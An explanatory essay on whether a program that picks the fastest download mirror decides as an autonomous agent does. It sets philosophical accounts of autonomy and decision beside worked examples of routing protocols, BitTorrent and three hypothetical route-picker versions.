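# Does a computer that picks an efficient download route decide as an autonomous agent does?

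## What does the argument claim?

Philosophers of mind and action ask what it takes to decide something rather than merely do it. The standard cases are human, such as someone accepting a job or turning down a second glass of wine because she has to drive home. Computers are a harder case, because much ordinary software also compares several options and ends up with one of them. Some people think this is deciding on a small scale. Others think it only looks like deciding, and that a real decision requires an agent that governs itself and knows what it is doing.

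A user wants to download a large file, and several servers hold copies of it. A program on her computer, the route-picker, estimates how long the download would take from each server and fetches the file from the one with the shortest estimate. Nobody tells it which server to use, and the user may not know that there was more than one. Yet few people would feel that her computer had made a decision.

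The internet runs on selections much like the one in the example. Sprenger (2015), in *The Politics of Micro-Decisions*, describes how computers at each junction in the network apply protocols, which are fixed rules for handling data. They determine how fast to process a packet of data, what priority it gets and which path to its destination is the most efficient. He calls these selections "micro-decisions" and warns against taking them for intentional human acts, because they happen automatically, in numbers and at speeds that no person could follow.

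### Two arguments

The case for a deep difference between the route-picker and a person has four steps.

1. The computer selects the route that scores best under a rule that someone gave it.
2. Selecting in this way needs neither autonomy nor self-awareness.
3. An autonomous agent's decisions need both.
4. So the computer's selection and the agent's decision differ in kind.

*Learning to Play* (2026), a book on game-playing programs, makes the argument's two main points, that most people would deny that computers have self-awareness and that humans decide on their own goals while a computer gets its goal from outside. The University of Cape Town's *Self-Driving Cars & Care Bots* (2025) goes further and recommends the word "independence" instead of "autonomy" for machines. On this view, humans can reflect on what they do, create ethical principles and take responsibility for their choices,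 whereas robots stay within their programming and lack the free will that autonomy requires.

The opposing argument starts from what deciding is.

5. To decide is to select among options in the light of a goal.
6. The route-picker selects among servers in the light of a goal, namely a short download.
7. People consist of mechanisms too, and they select by means of them.
8. So the route-picker and the person both decide, and the difference is one of degree.

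Premise 7 blocks the reply that the program does select, but that human selection contains an ingredient no mechanism could supply. The premise isn't enough to establish step 8, because two things whose parts obey the same physics can still differ in kind, as a radio receives broadcasts and a kettle doesn't receive them at all. To reach step 8, a defender of the opposing argument has to add either that autonomy and self-awareness have no bearing on whether a thing decides, or that they come in degrees and the route-picker has a very small amount. The University of Queensland's guidance on regulating autonomous systems describes autonomy as a continuum, but whether that helps the defender depends on which kind of autonomy the guidance means.

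### The terms

An agent in the thin sense is anything that senses its surroundings and acts on them towards a goal, such as a thermostat that registers the temperature of a room and switches the heating on or off. An agent in the thick sense acts for reasons of its own, like a driver who refuses another glass of wine because she wants to get home safely and believes that drinking it would make that less likely. Premise 3 concerns agents in the thick sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* also describes a very broad sense in which anything that causes a change is an agent, such as acid acting on a coin, so that agents are virtually everywhere. Philosophers usually mean something much narrower, a being that can act intentionally, and most of them tie acting intentionally to acting for a reason.

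Autonomy also comes in two sorts. Operational autonomy means running without human intervention once started, as a dishwasher does. Self-governing autonomy means setting, endorsing or revising the ends and principles one acts on. A woman whose parents expect her to take over the family shop has it when she considers whether she wants that life, decides she doesn't, and trains as a nurse. The second sort is the older idea, and Kant is its best-known theorist. It is also closer to the literal meaning of the word, which *Robot Autonomy vs. Human Autonomy* gives as "self-rule".

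Three further terms concern what a system registers about itself. Self-monitoring is measuring one's own states and using the measurements in control, as a phone does when it dims its screen because the battery is low. Self-awareness is representing oneself as oneself, as the one who is acting or thinking. For example, a man might join his colleagues in complaining about whoever left the office window open all weekend, then realize that he did it. He already had the facts about the window, but only now thinks of them as facts about himself. Phenomenal consciousness is having experiences, such as the pain of a stubbed toe or the taste of coffee, so that there is something it is like to be the system. The definitions don't imply that a system with one of these has the others, and nobody supposes that a phone feels tired because it monitors its battery.

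Two things differ in kind, with respect to some question, when one has a relevant property that the other lacks altogether. They differ in degree when both have the property and one has more of it. A swift and a sparrow differ in degree as fliers because the swift is faster, while a mole differs from both in kind because it can't fly at all. The property has to be relevant because any two things differ in kind in some respect (the swift has a forked tail and the sparrow doesn't), and step 4 would be trivial if any respect would do. People easily mix the two kinds of difference, as the Cape Town piece does. When it compares humans with apes and whales, it places the distinctness of human autonomy in the "depth" of abstract reasoning, which sounds like a matter of degree, but it treats machines as lacking autonomy altogether.

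### Where the meaning of "autonomy" can shift

According to premises 2 and 3, a person's decisions require autonomy and self-awareness and the computer's selection does not, so the two have different requirements. To conclude that they differ in kind, the argument must also assume that the computer lacks autonomy and self-awareness, which the four steps leave out. Not needing something is different from lacking it. For example, a calculator app doesn't need a camera, but most phones that run one have a camera. Few people would dispute the assumption for a computer that picks a download route. The argument also requires each word to keep the same meaning through all four steps, and this condition is more troublesome.

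If "autonomy" means operational autonomy throughout, premise 3 looks about right, since a shop assistant who has to call her manager about every refund does not decide on refunds. But premise 2 fails, because the route-picker compares options and selects one without anyone controlling it, and operational autonomy requires nothing more. If the program asked the user to click on a server, the user would be the one selecting.

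If the word instead means self-governing autonomy throughout, premise 2 is easy to accept, because a program can find the route with the shortest expected download time without considering whether speed is worth having. Premise 3 then becomes a large claim about human beings, that nobody decides anything without the ability to set or endorse ends. That may be true, but the example of the shop assistant no longer makes it obvious.

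A reader who takes premise 2 to be about self-governing autonomy and premise 3 to be about operational autonomy will find both convincing, but the conclusion will not follow from them.

This mistake is plausible because engineers and philosophers use the word "autonomous" differently. Funk and Coeckelbergh (2019) describe the technical use as empirical and descriptive and the use in human life as normative. Calling a robot autonomous describes how it runs, whereas calling a patient autonomous, among other things, gives her doctor a reason to respect her refusal. The technical use also varies. The *Taxonomy of Robot Autonomy for Human Robot Interaction* distinguishes six forms, including operational autonomy. HIIG, a Berlin research institute for internet and society, describes a progression from automatic systems, which react to a simple threshold, to automated systems, which follow rules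 their makers fixed in detail beforehand, and then to autonomous systems. By that standard the thermostat is automatic and the route-picker is automated, so an engineer, too, could decline to call the route-picker autonomous.

Some definitions don't clearly include or exclude the route-picker. *Symbolic Decision Theory and Autonomous Systems* (2013) defines an autonomous agent as one that can "set and achieve goals" and adapt to events without outside advice or assistance. The route-picker doesn't qualify, because it achieves a goal but doesn't set one. The same paper defines an autonomous decision maker as one that can pose and resolve questions about the state of its environment or about which actions would serve its goals. A program that works out which server is currently fastest comes fairly close to meeting that definition. Such differences help explain why, as the University of Queensland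 remarks of regulatory debates, people with different notions of autonomy talk past each other.

The meaning of "self-awareness" can shift in the same way. An explainer on Serious Science describes networks in which the route with the fewest junctions may be slow because of heavy traffic. Its solution is a "self-aware" network, which tracks its own situation and changes how it moves packets to use the best paths. In the terms above, this is self-monitoring. Anyone who uses the word this way will reject premise 2 without considering the man and the office window, because picking a good route on a busy network requires this kind of measurement.

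### Where the meaning of "decision" can shift

In the thin sense, a decision is any process that involves some comparison of options and settles which one comes about. Much writing on software uses this sense without comment. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) collects definitions of AI agents, including one on which agents "make decisions based on predefined goals". Anyone who describes agents this way has already given up premise 3, at least if autonomy includes a say over one's goals.

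In *The politics of micro-decisions*, a 2016 interview, Sprenger explains that one could also regard automated routing as the unconscious execution of decisions that people made in advance. He prefers to speak of decisions because the other description hides the political importance of what happens at the junctions, which determines who gets connected to whom and who doesn't. This is a reason to pay attention to routing, but it doesn't support premise 5, which is a claim about what deciding is.

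In his foreword to Sprenger's book, the anthropologist Christopher Kelty asks whether more than one kind of decision is involved. He compares the junctions to an administration that carries out laws, and the engineers who design the protocols to a legislature. In the download case, similarly, someone chose expected time as the measure, and the program applies it to tonight's servers. Both steps settle something, and a person can call both "decisions" without thinking they are alike.

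The computer scientist Bergstra draws the sharpest distinction between deciding and choosing. In *Decision Taking versus Action Determination* (2012), he reserves "decision taking" for an act by someone in a definite role, with explicit intentions and an explicit expectation of how the act will serve them. The act must produce tangible information that can lead others to put the decision into effect. Signing the contract for a second-hand car is a decision in this sense, and the contract is its outcome. Bergstra calls choosing from a menu of actions "action determination", and his example is a driver who sees a light turn red and has to settle whether to brake hard, brake gently or drive on. He concludes that software agents, like animals and the driver, "choose without deciding".

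Bergstra admits that his position depends on a "sufficiently exotic" definition, which nobody has to accept, but it is still awkward for both arguments. Against premise 5, it shows that someone can accept everything said about how the route-picker selects and still coherently deny that it decides. But the definition groups the driver at the lights with the route-picker, so it doesn't separate people from machines. It also leaves open that a program with the right records and a recognised role might one day take decisions, though Bergstra finds it hard to imagine such a role for something everyone knows is a machine.

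### Premise 3

If the terms keep the same meanings throughout, most of the dispute is about premise 3. Hardly anyone denies that the program applies a rule from outside, or that it can do so without governing or knowing itself.

For the argument to tell us anything about deciding, autonomy and self-awareness must contribute to the deciding, and we must be able to say what they contribute. Premise 3 is trivially true if it means only that an autonomous agent's decisions are made by an autonomous being. In the same sense, a licensed plumber's repairs are all made by someone with a licence, but she may well tighten a dripping tap in the same way as her unlicensed neighbour.

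Small choices raise a problem for premise 3. Suppose a shopper heads for the shorter queue while thinking about dinner. She has endorsed no principle of queueing, and she isn't thinking about herself. If she decided, premise 3 seems too strong. If she didn't, then much of what people do all day is no more a decision than the computer's choice of route. A defender can answer that the shopper was able to stop and reconsider, and that premise 3 requires only this ability. That seems to me the best version of the premise, but the defender still has to explain what the ability adds when it isn't used.

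Philosophers who stress autonomy are often concerned with moral agency, which is narrower than deciding. According to a summary by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, Carissa Véliz argues that an autonomous agent must be able both to govern itself and to respond to reasons, and that algorithms can't do this because they are not sentient. In *Moral Agents or Mindless Machines?*, Tollon examines a similar view held by Deborah Johnson and Merel Noorman. They allow that a program can act for someone, as an online trading system does the work of a stockbroker, but they hold that its decisions differ from human ones because its range of actions comes from its designers' intentions. A traffic light and a traffic officer do the same job, but only the officer can be judged morally. One can accept all of this and still wonder whether a computer decides autonomously when it manages a download queue, where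 nothing moral is at stake. Tollon worries instead that if autonomy means choosing freely how to act, nobody can apply the word with confidence until philosophers have settled whether human beings have free will.

Other philosophers separate acting for reasons from autonomy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Harry Frankfurt held that persons differ from other agents in that they reflect on their own motives and care which of them prevail. This implies that some agents do neither. Alfred Mele defends the standard theory of action, on which an action is intentional when the right mental states, such as beliefs, desires and intentions, cause it in the right way. He regards autonomous agency as a more refined achievement that the theory was not meant to explain. If Mele is right, a being could decide for reasons of its own without being autonomous in the self-governing sense,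 and premise 3 would be false of agents in general. The route-picking computer would still need reasons of its own to count as deciding.

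## What does the computer do when it picks a route?

A home computer hardly ever chooses the path its data take across the internet. It divides the data into packets, labels each one with its destination address and sends them to a router, a device that joins networks and forwards packets between them. In most homes this is the box that came from the internet provider. That router passes each packet to another router, and so on until the packet arrives. Each router determines only the next step. A downloaded file travels from the server to the home, so the user's computer has even less influence over its path.

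The computer chooses where to send its requests. If three servers hold copies of a file, the data from each may take a different path, so a program that picks a server also picks a path, though it has no map of the paths.

### How routers find a path

The internet consists of separately run networks, such as those of universities, companies and internet providers. Engineers call each one an autonomous system, where "autonomous" means only that one organisation administers the network. *Learning with Semantics* (2024) reports that there were over 73,000 of them in June 2023. Routers find paths differently within a network than between networks.

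Inside a network, many routers follow a protocol called OSPF (Open Shortest Path First), which *OSPF Version 2* (Moy, 1998) describes in full. Each router sends out a description of its own links, and the other routers pass it on until all of them hold an identical map of the network. Every link on the map has a cost, and traffic tends to take the links with low costs. The administrator sets these costs as numbers without a unit, so a low cost may reflect a fast cable, a cheap one or the administrator's wish to send traffic that way.

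Each router then uses Dijkstra's algorithm to calculate the path with the lowest total weight from itself to every destination. Suppose router S has to send packets to router T, and two other routers, A and B, lie between them. The links have weights of 4 from S to A, 5 from S to B, 2 between A and B, 7 from A to T and 3 from B to T. S keeps a list of candidates, which are routers it has found some path to, and makes one of them final at each step.

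1. S has direct links to A and B, so A goes on the list at 4 and B at 5.
2. A is the cheapest candidate, so its cost of 4 becomes final. Reaching B through A would cost 4 + 2 = 6, which is worse than 5, so B's entry stays as it is. T goes on the list at 4 + 7 = 11.
3. B is now the cheapest candidate, and its cost of 5 becomes final. Reaching T through B costs 5 + 3 = 8, which replaces the 11.
4. T is the only candidate left, so its cost of 8 becomes final. The best path is S–B–T.

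The candidate with the lowest total weight can become final because no route found later could have a lower one. Any other route to A, for example, would have to begin with the link from S to B, which already has a weight of 5. The method also avoids the mistake of a simpler rule, always taking the onward link with the lowest weight, which would send a packet from S to A, then to B, then to T, for a total weight of 9.

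If the administrator raises the weight of the link from S to B from 5 to 9, the routers spread the new number and calculate again. A still becomes final at 4, but the route to B through A now has a lower total, 6, than the direct link. The total to T is 11 through A alone and 6 + 3 = 9 through A and B, so the best path is S–A–B–T. The old path would total 12. S calculates the new path from the changed number on the map, so nobody has to specify it.

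S has calculated the whole path, but it uses only the first step. It forwards the packet to A, which forwards it according to its own calculation. The steps are consistent because the routers run the same calculation on the same map. If two paths tie, OSPF splits the traffic between them.

Networks do not share a map of this sort with one another, partly because operators treat their arrangements as trade secrets. Instead, they use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP), in which each network tells its neighbours which destinations it can reach and which networks a packet would cross on the way. According to *Stable Internet Routing Without Global Coordination* (Gao and Rexford, 2001), a router that receives several such announcements first takes the route with the highest "local preference", a number that the operator assigns. It compares how many networks each route crosses only if routes tie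 on that number, and further tie-breaks follow.

Operators usually set the local preference for financial reasons. A customer network pays its provider to carry its traffic, while commercial "peers" exchange their customers' traffic for free. An operator therefore has a reason to prefer routes through a customer, then a peer, then its own provider. If a network can reach a download server through a customer, crossing four networks, or through its provider, crossing two, it uses the customer's route under this ranking, even if the provider's would be quicker.

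To keep routing stable, Gao and Rexford recommended that operators never rank a peer's or provider's route above a customer's. If neighbouring networks have conflicting preferences, one may change its route and lead the others to change theirs. That makes the first change again, and the cycle can continue indefinitely. Gao and Rexford proved that their guidelines prevent this cycle.

Researchers still use the ranking to model the internet, for instance in *Understanding the Stealthy BGP Hijacking Risk in the ROV Era* (2026), but it is only an approximation. *Investigating Interdomain Routing Policies in the Wild* (Anwar, Niaz and colleagues, 2015) traced the paths from test devices in 633 networks to 14 large content providers. The standard model correctly predicted 64.7 per cent of the routing decisions and failed on 34.3 per cent. Some of the failures may come from errors in the study's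 map of who pays whom, and others from operators who treat certain destinations differently. Only 8.3 per cent of the decisions fitted neither the commercial ranking nor the shortest path. *20 Years of Inferring Inter-domain Routing Policies* (Kastanakis, Giotsas and colleagues, 2023) found that path selection depends less on commercial relationships than it used to. Commercial policy still explains much of where packets go, and speed often has little influence.

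### What the computer selects

The home computer itself first selects a network interface, the hardware through which data leave the machine. A laptop may have both a cable and a Wi-Fi connection, and its operating system has to send each packet through one of them.

The computer also needs an address for the server. The name of a download site often stands for several numerical addresses, some in the older IPv4 format and some in the newer IPv6. The standard *Default Address Selection for Internet Protocol Version 6 (IPv6)* (Thaler, Draves and colleagues, 2012) gives ten rules for sorting them. The computer compares two addresses by the first rule and moves on to the next only if they tie. One rule puts addresses the computer can reach ahead of those it can't. Under a later rule, the computer looks up each address in a table of priorities, which by default puts ordinary IPv6 addresses ahead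 of IPv4 ones. The ninth rule puts first the address that shares the most leading digits with the computer's own, and the tenth leaves the order as it was.

None of the ten rules mentions speed. The standard allows a system to replace the last two if it can tell which address will perform best, but the earlier rules may already have settled the order. An administrator can also edit the table, for example to put IPv4 first.

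Many programs try another address if the first is slow to connect. *Happy Eyeballs Version 2* (Schinazi and Pauly, 2017) describes one such method. The computer looks up IPv6 and IPv4 addresses at nearly the same moment. If the IPv4 answer arrives first, it waits a recommended 50 milliseconds for the IPv6 answer, because IPv6 is preferred. It then sorts the addresses, alternating between the two kinds, and tries to connect to the first. If that attempt hasn't succeeded after 250 milliseconds, the default delay, it starts a second without abandoning the first, and so on down the list. As soon as one connection succeeds, the computer cancels the others. The recommended minimum delay between attempts is 100 milliseconds, the absolute minimum is 10 milliseconds and the recommended maximum is 2 seconds.

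The head start can let a slower server connect first. Suppose the first server on the list takes 270 milliseconds to connect and the second takes only 40. The second attempt begins after 250 milliseconds, so it would finish at 290, 20 milliseconds after the first. This method is meant to spare the user a long wait when an address is broken, and it can do this without finding the fastest server. The server that connects fastest also may not be the one that delivers a large file fastest.

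A computer may also keep a record of how long each address has taken to respond. Schinazi and Pauly recommend that it use this record to move quicker addresses up the list when addresses tie on most of the ordinary rules. It should delete the record when it moves to a different network, because times measured at home are a poor guide to times in a café. Pauly, Schinazi and colleagues (2026) propose an update to the procedure in *Happy Eyeballs Version 3*, which was still a draft in July 2026.

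BitTorrent, a system for sharing large files, gives the user's computer more choices. People downloading the same file send parts of it to one another, so no single server has to supply everyone. In *Incentives Build Robustness in BitTorrent*, Cohen (2003) describes how his program divides a file into pieces, typically of a quarter of a megabyte, and selects which to fetch next. It generally starts with the piece held by the fewest of the computers it is connected to. If nine of them have one piece and only one has another, the program fetches the second piece first, in case its only holder disconnects. But a computer that has just joined has nothing to share yet and needs a complete piece soon. Rare pieces tend to arrive slowly, so it picks pieces at random until it has a complete one.

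The program downloads from every peer it can and is selective only about uploading. Every ten seconds it ranks its peers by how fast they have been sending it data, averaged over roughly the last 20 seconds, and uploads to the fastest. By default it uploads to four peers at a time. This rewards peers that send data, but the program would never find better peers if it dealt only with its current ones. It therefore also uploads to one peer regardless of how much that peer has sent, and changes which peer this is every 30 seconds. That is long enough for the new peer to respond and for the data to reach full speed in both directions.

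Cohen designed these rules to make cooperation worthwhile for each user, and they worked well enough for wide use. But *Do Incentives Build Robustness in BitTorrent?*, which models the system with data from real use, finds that every peer gives away some capacity that doesn't directly improve its own downloads. A program can be written to exploit this.

### Three versions of the route-picker

The route-picker is simpler than BitTorrent because it downloads from one server at a time and uploads nothing in return. The three versions below and their numbers are hypothetical. In each, the user wants a 1,200-megabyte (MB) file that is available from three mirrors (servers with identical copies), called A, B and C.

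Version 1 takes the first mirror on a fixed list, which is A. If A delivers 12 MB per second, the download takes 100 seconds. Version 1 would use A even if B were ten times as fast, because it measures nothing. It is only loosely a "route-picker", but plenty of useful software needs nothing more, and it serves as a baseline for the other two versions.

Version 2 measures. It fetches a small sample from each mirror, estimates the speed of each and calculates how long the download would take. Where R is the number of megabytes still to fetch and v(i) is the estimated speed of mirror i, the expected time is

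T(i) = R / v(i)

and the choice rule is: take the mirror i for which T(i) is smallest.

The rule that scores each option, here T(i), is called an objective function, and a procedure that scores the options and returns the best one is called an optimiser. Version 2 repeats the calculation during the download. Mirror B looks best at the start, but after 20 seconds its speed drops from 20 to 5 MB per second. By then 400 MB have arrived and 800 MB remain.

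| Mirror | Speed at the start | Time for 1,200 MB | Speed after 20 seconds | Time for the remaining 800 MB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 MB/s | 100 s | 12 MB/s | 67 s |
| B | 20 MB/s | 60 s | 5 MB/s | 160 s |
| C | 8 MB/s | 150 s | 8 MB/s | 100 s |

The program switches to A and finishes about 87 seconds after it began. If it had stayed with B, the download would have taken 180 seconds.

This formula leaves out the time it takes to set up a new connection. If switching took 5 seconds, the programmer could add that to the time for every mirror except the current one. With 800 MB left, the program would still switch from B to A, because finishing from A would take about 72 seconds, including the switch, and finishing from B would take 160. With only 40 MB left, it would stay with B, because finishing there would take 8 seconds, while switching to A and finishing there would take about 8.3.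 The program's selection can therefore differ even when the mirrors and their speeds are the same, depending on what the programmer includes in the formula.

Version 2 discards its measurements when the download ends, so it has to test the mirrors again the next day. Version 3 keeps an estimate for each mirror and corrects it after each download. To keep the example simple, it picks a mirror by the same choice rule at the start and then stays with it until the file is complete. If m is the speed it measured during the download, the update rule is

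new v(i) = old v(i) + 0.2 × (m − old v(i))

The step size, 0.2, determines how far the estimate moves towards the latest measurement. A step size of 1 would replace the old estimate with that measurement, and a step size of 0 would leave the estimate unchanged.

Suppose version 3 starts with estimates of 12 for A, 20 for B and 8 for C, but B has permanently slowed to 5 MB per second. The first download lowers B's estimate from 20 to 20 + 0.2 × (5 − 20) = 17. That is still the highest of the three, so the program uses B again. Three more downloads at 5 MB per second lower the estimate to 14.6, 12.7 and 11.1. B's estimate is now below A's, so the fifth download comes from A.

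Each of the four downloads that corrected the estimate took 240 seconds, while A would have needed 100. With a step size of 0.5, the estimate would have fallen to 12.5 and then to 8.75, so the program would have switched after two downloads, but it would also have reacted more strongly to a single bad evening. The right weight for past downloads depends on how quickly conditions change. Cohen reports that earlier versions of BitTorrent ranked peers by long-term totals and performed poorly, because available capacity changes too fast for old totals to be a good guide.

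Another weakness of version 3 is that it updates only the estimate for the mirror it has just used, so once it moves to A, its estimate for B stops changing. If B recovers to 20 MB per second and A stays at 12, the program could keep using A forever. It could avoid this by occasionally trying another mirror regardless of its estimate, much as BitTorrent makes trial uploads. One trial download from B at 20 MB per second would raise B's estimate from 11.1 to about 12.9, and the program would return to B.

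Only a small set of numbers therefore changes in version 3. After a month of use, two copies of the program on different computers may select different mirrors for the same file, and their programmer may be unable to predict which. Both copies still have the same choice rule, update rule and step size, and both still minimise expected download time.

No version questions that goal. If a fast download would disrupt the user's video call, the program still takes the fastest mirror, because nothing in T(i) represents the call. No version refuses a job either. When every mirror is offline, the download fails because the file is unavailable, not because the program declined to fetch it. No version takes into account why the user wants the file, so a holiday film, a stolen customer database and a file the user already downloaded an hour ago are all handled the same way. A programmer could add a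 rule for any of these cases, such as a speed limit during video calls, and the program would then apply that rule along with the rest.

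## Is taking the best-scoring option a decision?

Many software engineers would say that the route-picker decides, even though it can't question its goal or turn down a job. Wooldridge's introductory chapter, *Intelligent Agents*, describes agents as computer systems that "decide for themselves" what to do to meet their design objectives. He even says a thermostat has a "decision making component", which consists of two rules: turn the heating on if the room is too cold, and turn it off if the temperature is OK.

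Definitions of this sort are functional, meaning that they concern what a system does with its inputs and outputs, regardless of what it is made of or whether it experiences anything. They classify the three versions of the route-picker differently. Version 1 always uses mirror A. Version 2 measures the mirrors and can switch during a download. Version 3 keeps an estimate for each mirror and corrects it after using that mirror.

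### Sensing and acting

Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig give one of the best-known definitions of an agent in their textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. An agent is anything we can view as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through effectors, the parts it acts with. In version 2, the speed measurements are the perceptions and the requests to mirrors are the actions. But Franklin and Graesser (1996) point out in *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?* that this definition depends heavily on what counts as sensing and acting. If any input is sensing and any output is acting, every program is an agent. Version 1 would then qualify because the user enters a file name and a download starts.

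Another textbook adds reasoning to the list. *Agents Situated in Environments* defines an agent as a coupling of perception, reasoning and acting, and the parts need not all belong to a machine. A computer that gives advice can form one agent with a person who gives it information and carries out the task. If version 2 only displayed the three download times and let the user click on one, the two together could be an agent in this sense, although only the user would select a route.

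Russell and Norvig's *rational* agent is closer to taking the best-scoring option. It takes the action with the best expected result, given what it has perceived, what it already knows and what it can do. If a good result means a fast download, version 2 meets this standard. So does version 3, even when it keeps using mirror B after B has slowed down, because B still has the highest estimate and a rational agent can be wrong. But occasionally trying another mirror might save time over a month, so version 3 could be rational about each download without being rational about the whole series.

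Version 1 has no information about speed and no means of getting any, so mirror A is as good a guess as the others and taking it is rational. A programmer could make it irrational by giving it a speed test that it never runs.

### Four marks of an agent

Wooldridge and Nicholas Jennings proposed a longer definition in 1995, with four properties: autonomy, reactivity, pro-activeness and social ability. In his own chapter, Wooldridge requires only autonomy for an agent, but all four properties for an intelligent agent.

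Autonomy here means acting without direct intervention and controlling one's own behaviour and internal state. All three versions run unattended. However, Wooldridge contrasts agents with objects, which are program components that hold data and offer operations on it. An object controls its data, but other components can trigger the operations it offers them at any time. The user can likewise trigger the route-picker at any time. Versions 2 and 3 control which mirror they use, but no version controls whether to download.

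Reactivity means responding in good time to changes in the environment. Version 2 does this when it leaves B in the middle of a download. Version 1 doesn't. Version 3 responds, but only after 16 minutes of slow downloading spread over four files, which is too slow to count as reactive.

Pro-activeness is pursuing a goal by taking the initiative. Wooldridge observes that pursuing a goal is easy for software, because any ordinary procedure has one, the result its author intended. But such a procedure relies on conditions staying the same while it runs and on the goal still being worth reaching at the end. Version 2 can cope with a change in the mirrors' speeds, but it would keep downloading the file even if the user had meanwhile copied it from a colleague. No version starts a download without a request. Version 3 would come a little closer to initiative if it made trial downloads from mirrors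 with poor estimates, because no change in the mirrors would prompt these trials.

Social ability requires more than the routine exchange of data between computers. People often depend on others who have aims of their own, so they have to negotiate, cooperate or pay. The route-picker only sends requests and receives files. BitTorrent is a better candidate for social ability because it uploads to the peers that send it the most, which somewhat resembles a trade, but it doesn't reason about those peers' aims.

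### Telling an agent from a program

Franklin and Graesser wanted a definition that would not make every program an agent. They define an autonomous agent as a system that is part of an environment, which it senses and acts on over time, in pursuit of its own agenda and so as to affect what it senses in the future. That agenda can include goals that someone else designed in. Most programs don't qualify because an agent must keep running over time and its actions must affect what it senses later.

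A payroll program fails both tests. The payslips it prints don't normally affect the data it reads next month, and after each run it stops until someone runs it again. A spell checker that runs on command typically fails too, but one that corrects text as the user types might well be an agent. A thermostat passes, because the heating it turns on changes the temperature it measures next. Franklin and Graesser accept this result as one of the risks of proposing a definition.

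Version 1 resembles the payroll program, while Version 2 resembles the spell checker that monitors the user's typing. Version 2 keeps measuring throughout the download, and switching from B to A changes what it measures afterward.

Version 3 makes one selection per download and then does nothing until the next request, so a single run looks like a run of the payroll program. But it measures only the mirror it selects, and that measurement can change a later selection. Over a month, it senses, acts and affects what it senses. Whether version 3 counts as an autonomous agent therefore depends on whether the system is a single run or the installed program together with its stored estimates. If it is the installed program, it also belongs to a narrower class in Franklin and Graesser's scheme, learning agents, which change their behaviour based on experience.

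Passing this test doesn't depend on scoring options. The thermostat only compares a temperature with a threshold, which involves no scoring, and it passes. A spreadsheet that finds the cheapest of forty phone tariffs fails, even though it takes the best-scoring option.

### Choosing a level of description

Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, give three guidelines for being an agent. The system must be interactive, meaning it responds to a stimulus by changing its state; autonomous, meaning it can also change its state without a stimulus; and adaptable, meaning it can change the rules by which its state changes.

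Whether a system meets these guidelines depends on the level of abstraction, which is the set of features used to describe it. A driver might describe a car by its speed and fuel level, while a mechanic would add the oil pressure. The mechanic may therefore see an obvious cause for a change that seems to the driver to have none.

Suppose the user can observe only her own requests and the mirror in use. At this level, all three versions are interactive, because each starts a download when she requests one. Version 1 is only interactive. Version 2 is also autonomous, because it switches from B to A after 20 seconds without any action from her. Version 3 never switches during a download, but it is adaptable, because the same request leads to B the first four times and to A after that.

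An engineer who can also observe each mirror's speed will no longer call version 2 autonomous, because the drop in B's speed is a visible stimulus for the switch. The engineer will still call version 3 adaptable, because it uses different mirrors for the second and fifth downloads even though the speeds are the same before both. The programmer, who can also observe the stored estimates, will no longer call version 3 adaptable, because the estimates are part of the program's state and the rules for using and correcting them never change.

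The programmer's more detailed view of the program doesn't show that the user is under an illusion, because the same reasoning would apply to people. If we could observe every state of a man's brain and knew the laws that govern it, we would not see him change those laws when he learned to avoid a slow road, but we would still say that he had adapted. Neither the man nor the computer seems adaptable when described in full detail, so such a description can't show that the computer lacks something he has.

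*Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (2008), a reply to Floridi and Sanders, uses levels of abstraction to show how computers differ from human moral agents. It considers whether an artificial agent that changes its own programming could become so autonomous that its designer is no longer responsible for what it does. Version 3 is far from being such an agent, because it changes only three numbers, not its programming.

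### Choosing without deciding

Bergstra's claim that software agents choose without deciding rests on what he thinks a decision produces. *Informatics Perspectives on Decision Taking* (Bergstra, 2011) describes a decision's outcome as information that people can store, and *Decision Taking versus Promise Issuing* (Bergstra, 2013) separates this outcome from the consequences of putting it into effect. Suppose a head teacher signs a notice that her school will close on Friday because of snow. The notice is the outcome, and the empty classrooms on Friday are a consequence. Because of her role, parents and teachers will act on the notice even if she goes home after signing it.

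Version 2 selects a mirror and connects to it, with no such notice in between. Bergstra thinks this is normal for choices an agent makes in real time, because there is often no time to construct such an outcome. Version 3 does store numbers that guide its later selections, but they measure how fast the mirrors are and don't specify what anyone is to do.

A programmer could easily make the program issue something more like a notice, such as "use mirror A until Friday" written in a shared file that every computer in the office might follow. The expected download time might count as the explicit expectation that Bergstra requires, but it is harder to give the program the required role. The other computers would follow the file only because an administrator had set them up to do so, so the authority would seem to be hers.

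Bergstra later added a second form, "internalized" decision taking, to the form that delivers an outcome to others. He connects it with the philosopher Marc Slors's theory of self-programming. An addition like this seems necessary, since a woman who silently resolves to give up smoking has surely decided something, even though she delivers no outcome to anyone else. But if private outcomes count, the lack of a public one no longer explains why the route-picker doesn't decide. The explanation would have to be that the program has no intentions, which needs a separate argument.

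### If the same actions had different effects

On an evening when mirror A is the fastest, versions 1 and 2 both download from A. Someone who recorded only which mirror each one used could not tell them apart. They differ in what they would have done if A had been slow.

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) use this kind of difference to propose a definition of an agent as a system that would change its policy, or rule for what to do in each situation, if its actions had different effects. A rock may be exactly the right size to block a pipe, but it isn't an agent because it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit is an agent by this definition, because it would change the price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to it.

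Their main illustration is a mouse on a strip of three squares. It starts in the middle and goes left or right, but the floor is icy, so it ends up where it meant to go with a probability of only 0.75 and otherwise slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with a probability of 0.9 and on the left with a probability of 0.1. If the mouse goes right, its chance of getting the cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

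and if it goes left, the chance is 0.30. It should therefore go right. If someone now puts the cheese on the left nine times out of ten, the two chances change places, and a mouse that can learn this from repeated trials will start going left. It will also start going left if the cheese stays where it was but the ice changes so that the mouse usually slips. In both cases its policy changes because its actions have different effects.

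Kenton and colleagues can also identify the mouse's goal from how its behaviour responds to changes, without assuming in advance what the goal is. The ice matters to the mouse's policy only because the mouse's position affects whether it gets the cheese. If they cut that connection in their model, changes in the ice no longer affect what the mouse does. Getting the cheese matters to the policy even when nothing further depends on it, so the method identifies that as the goal.

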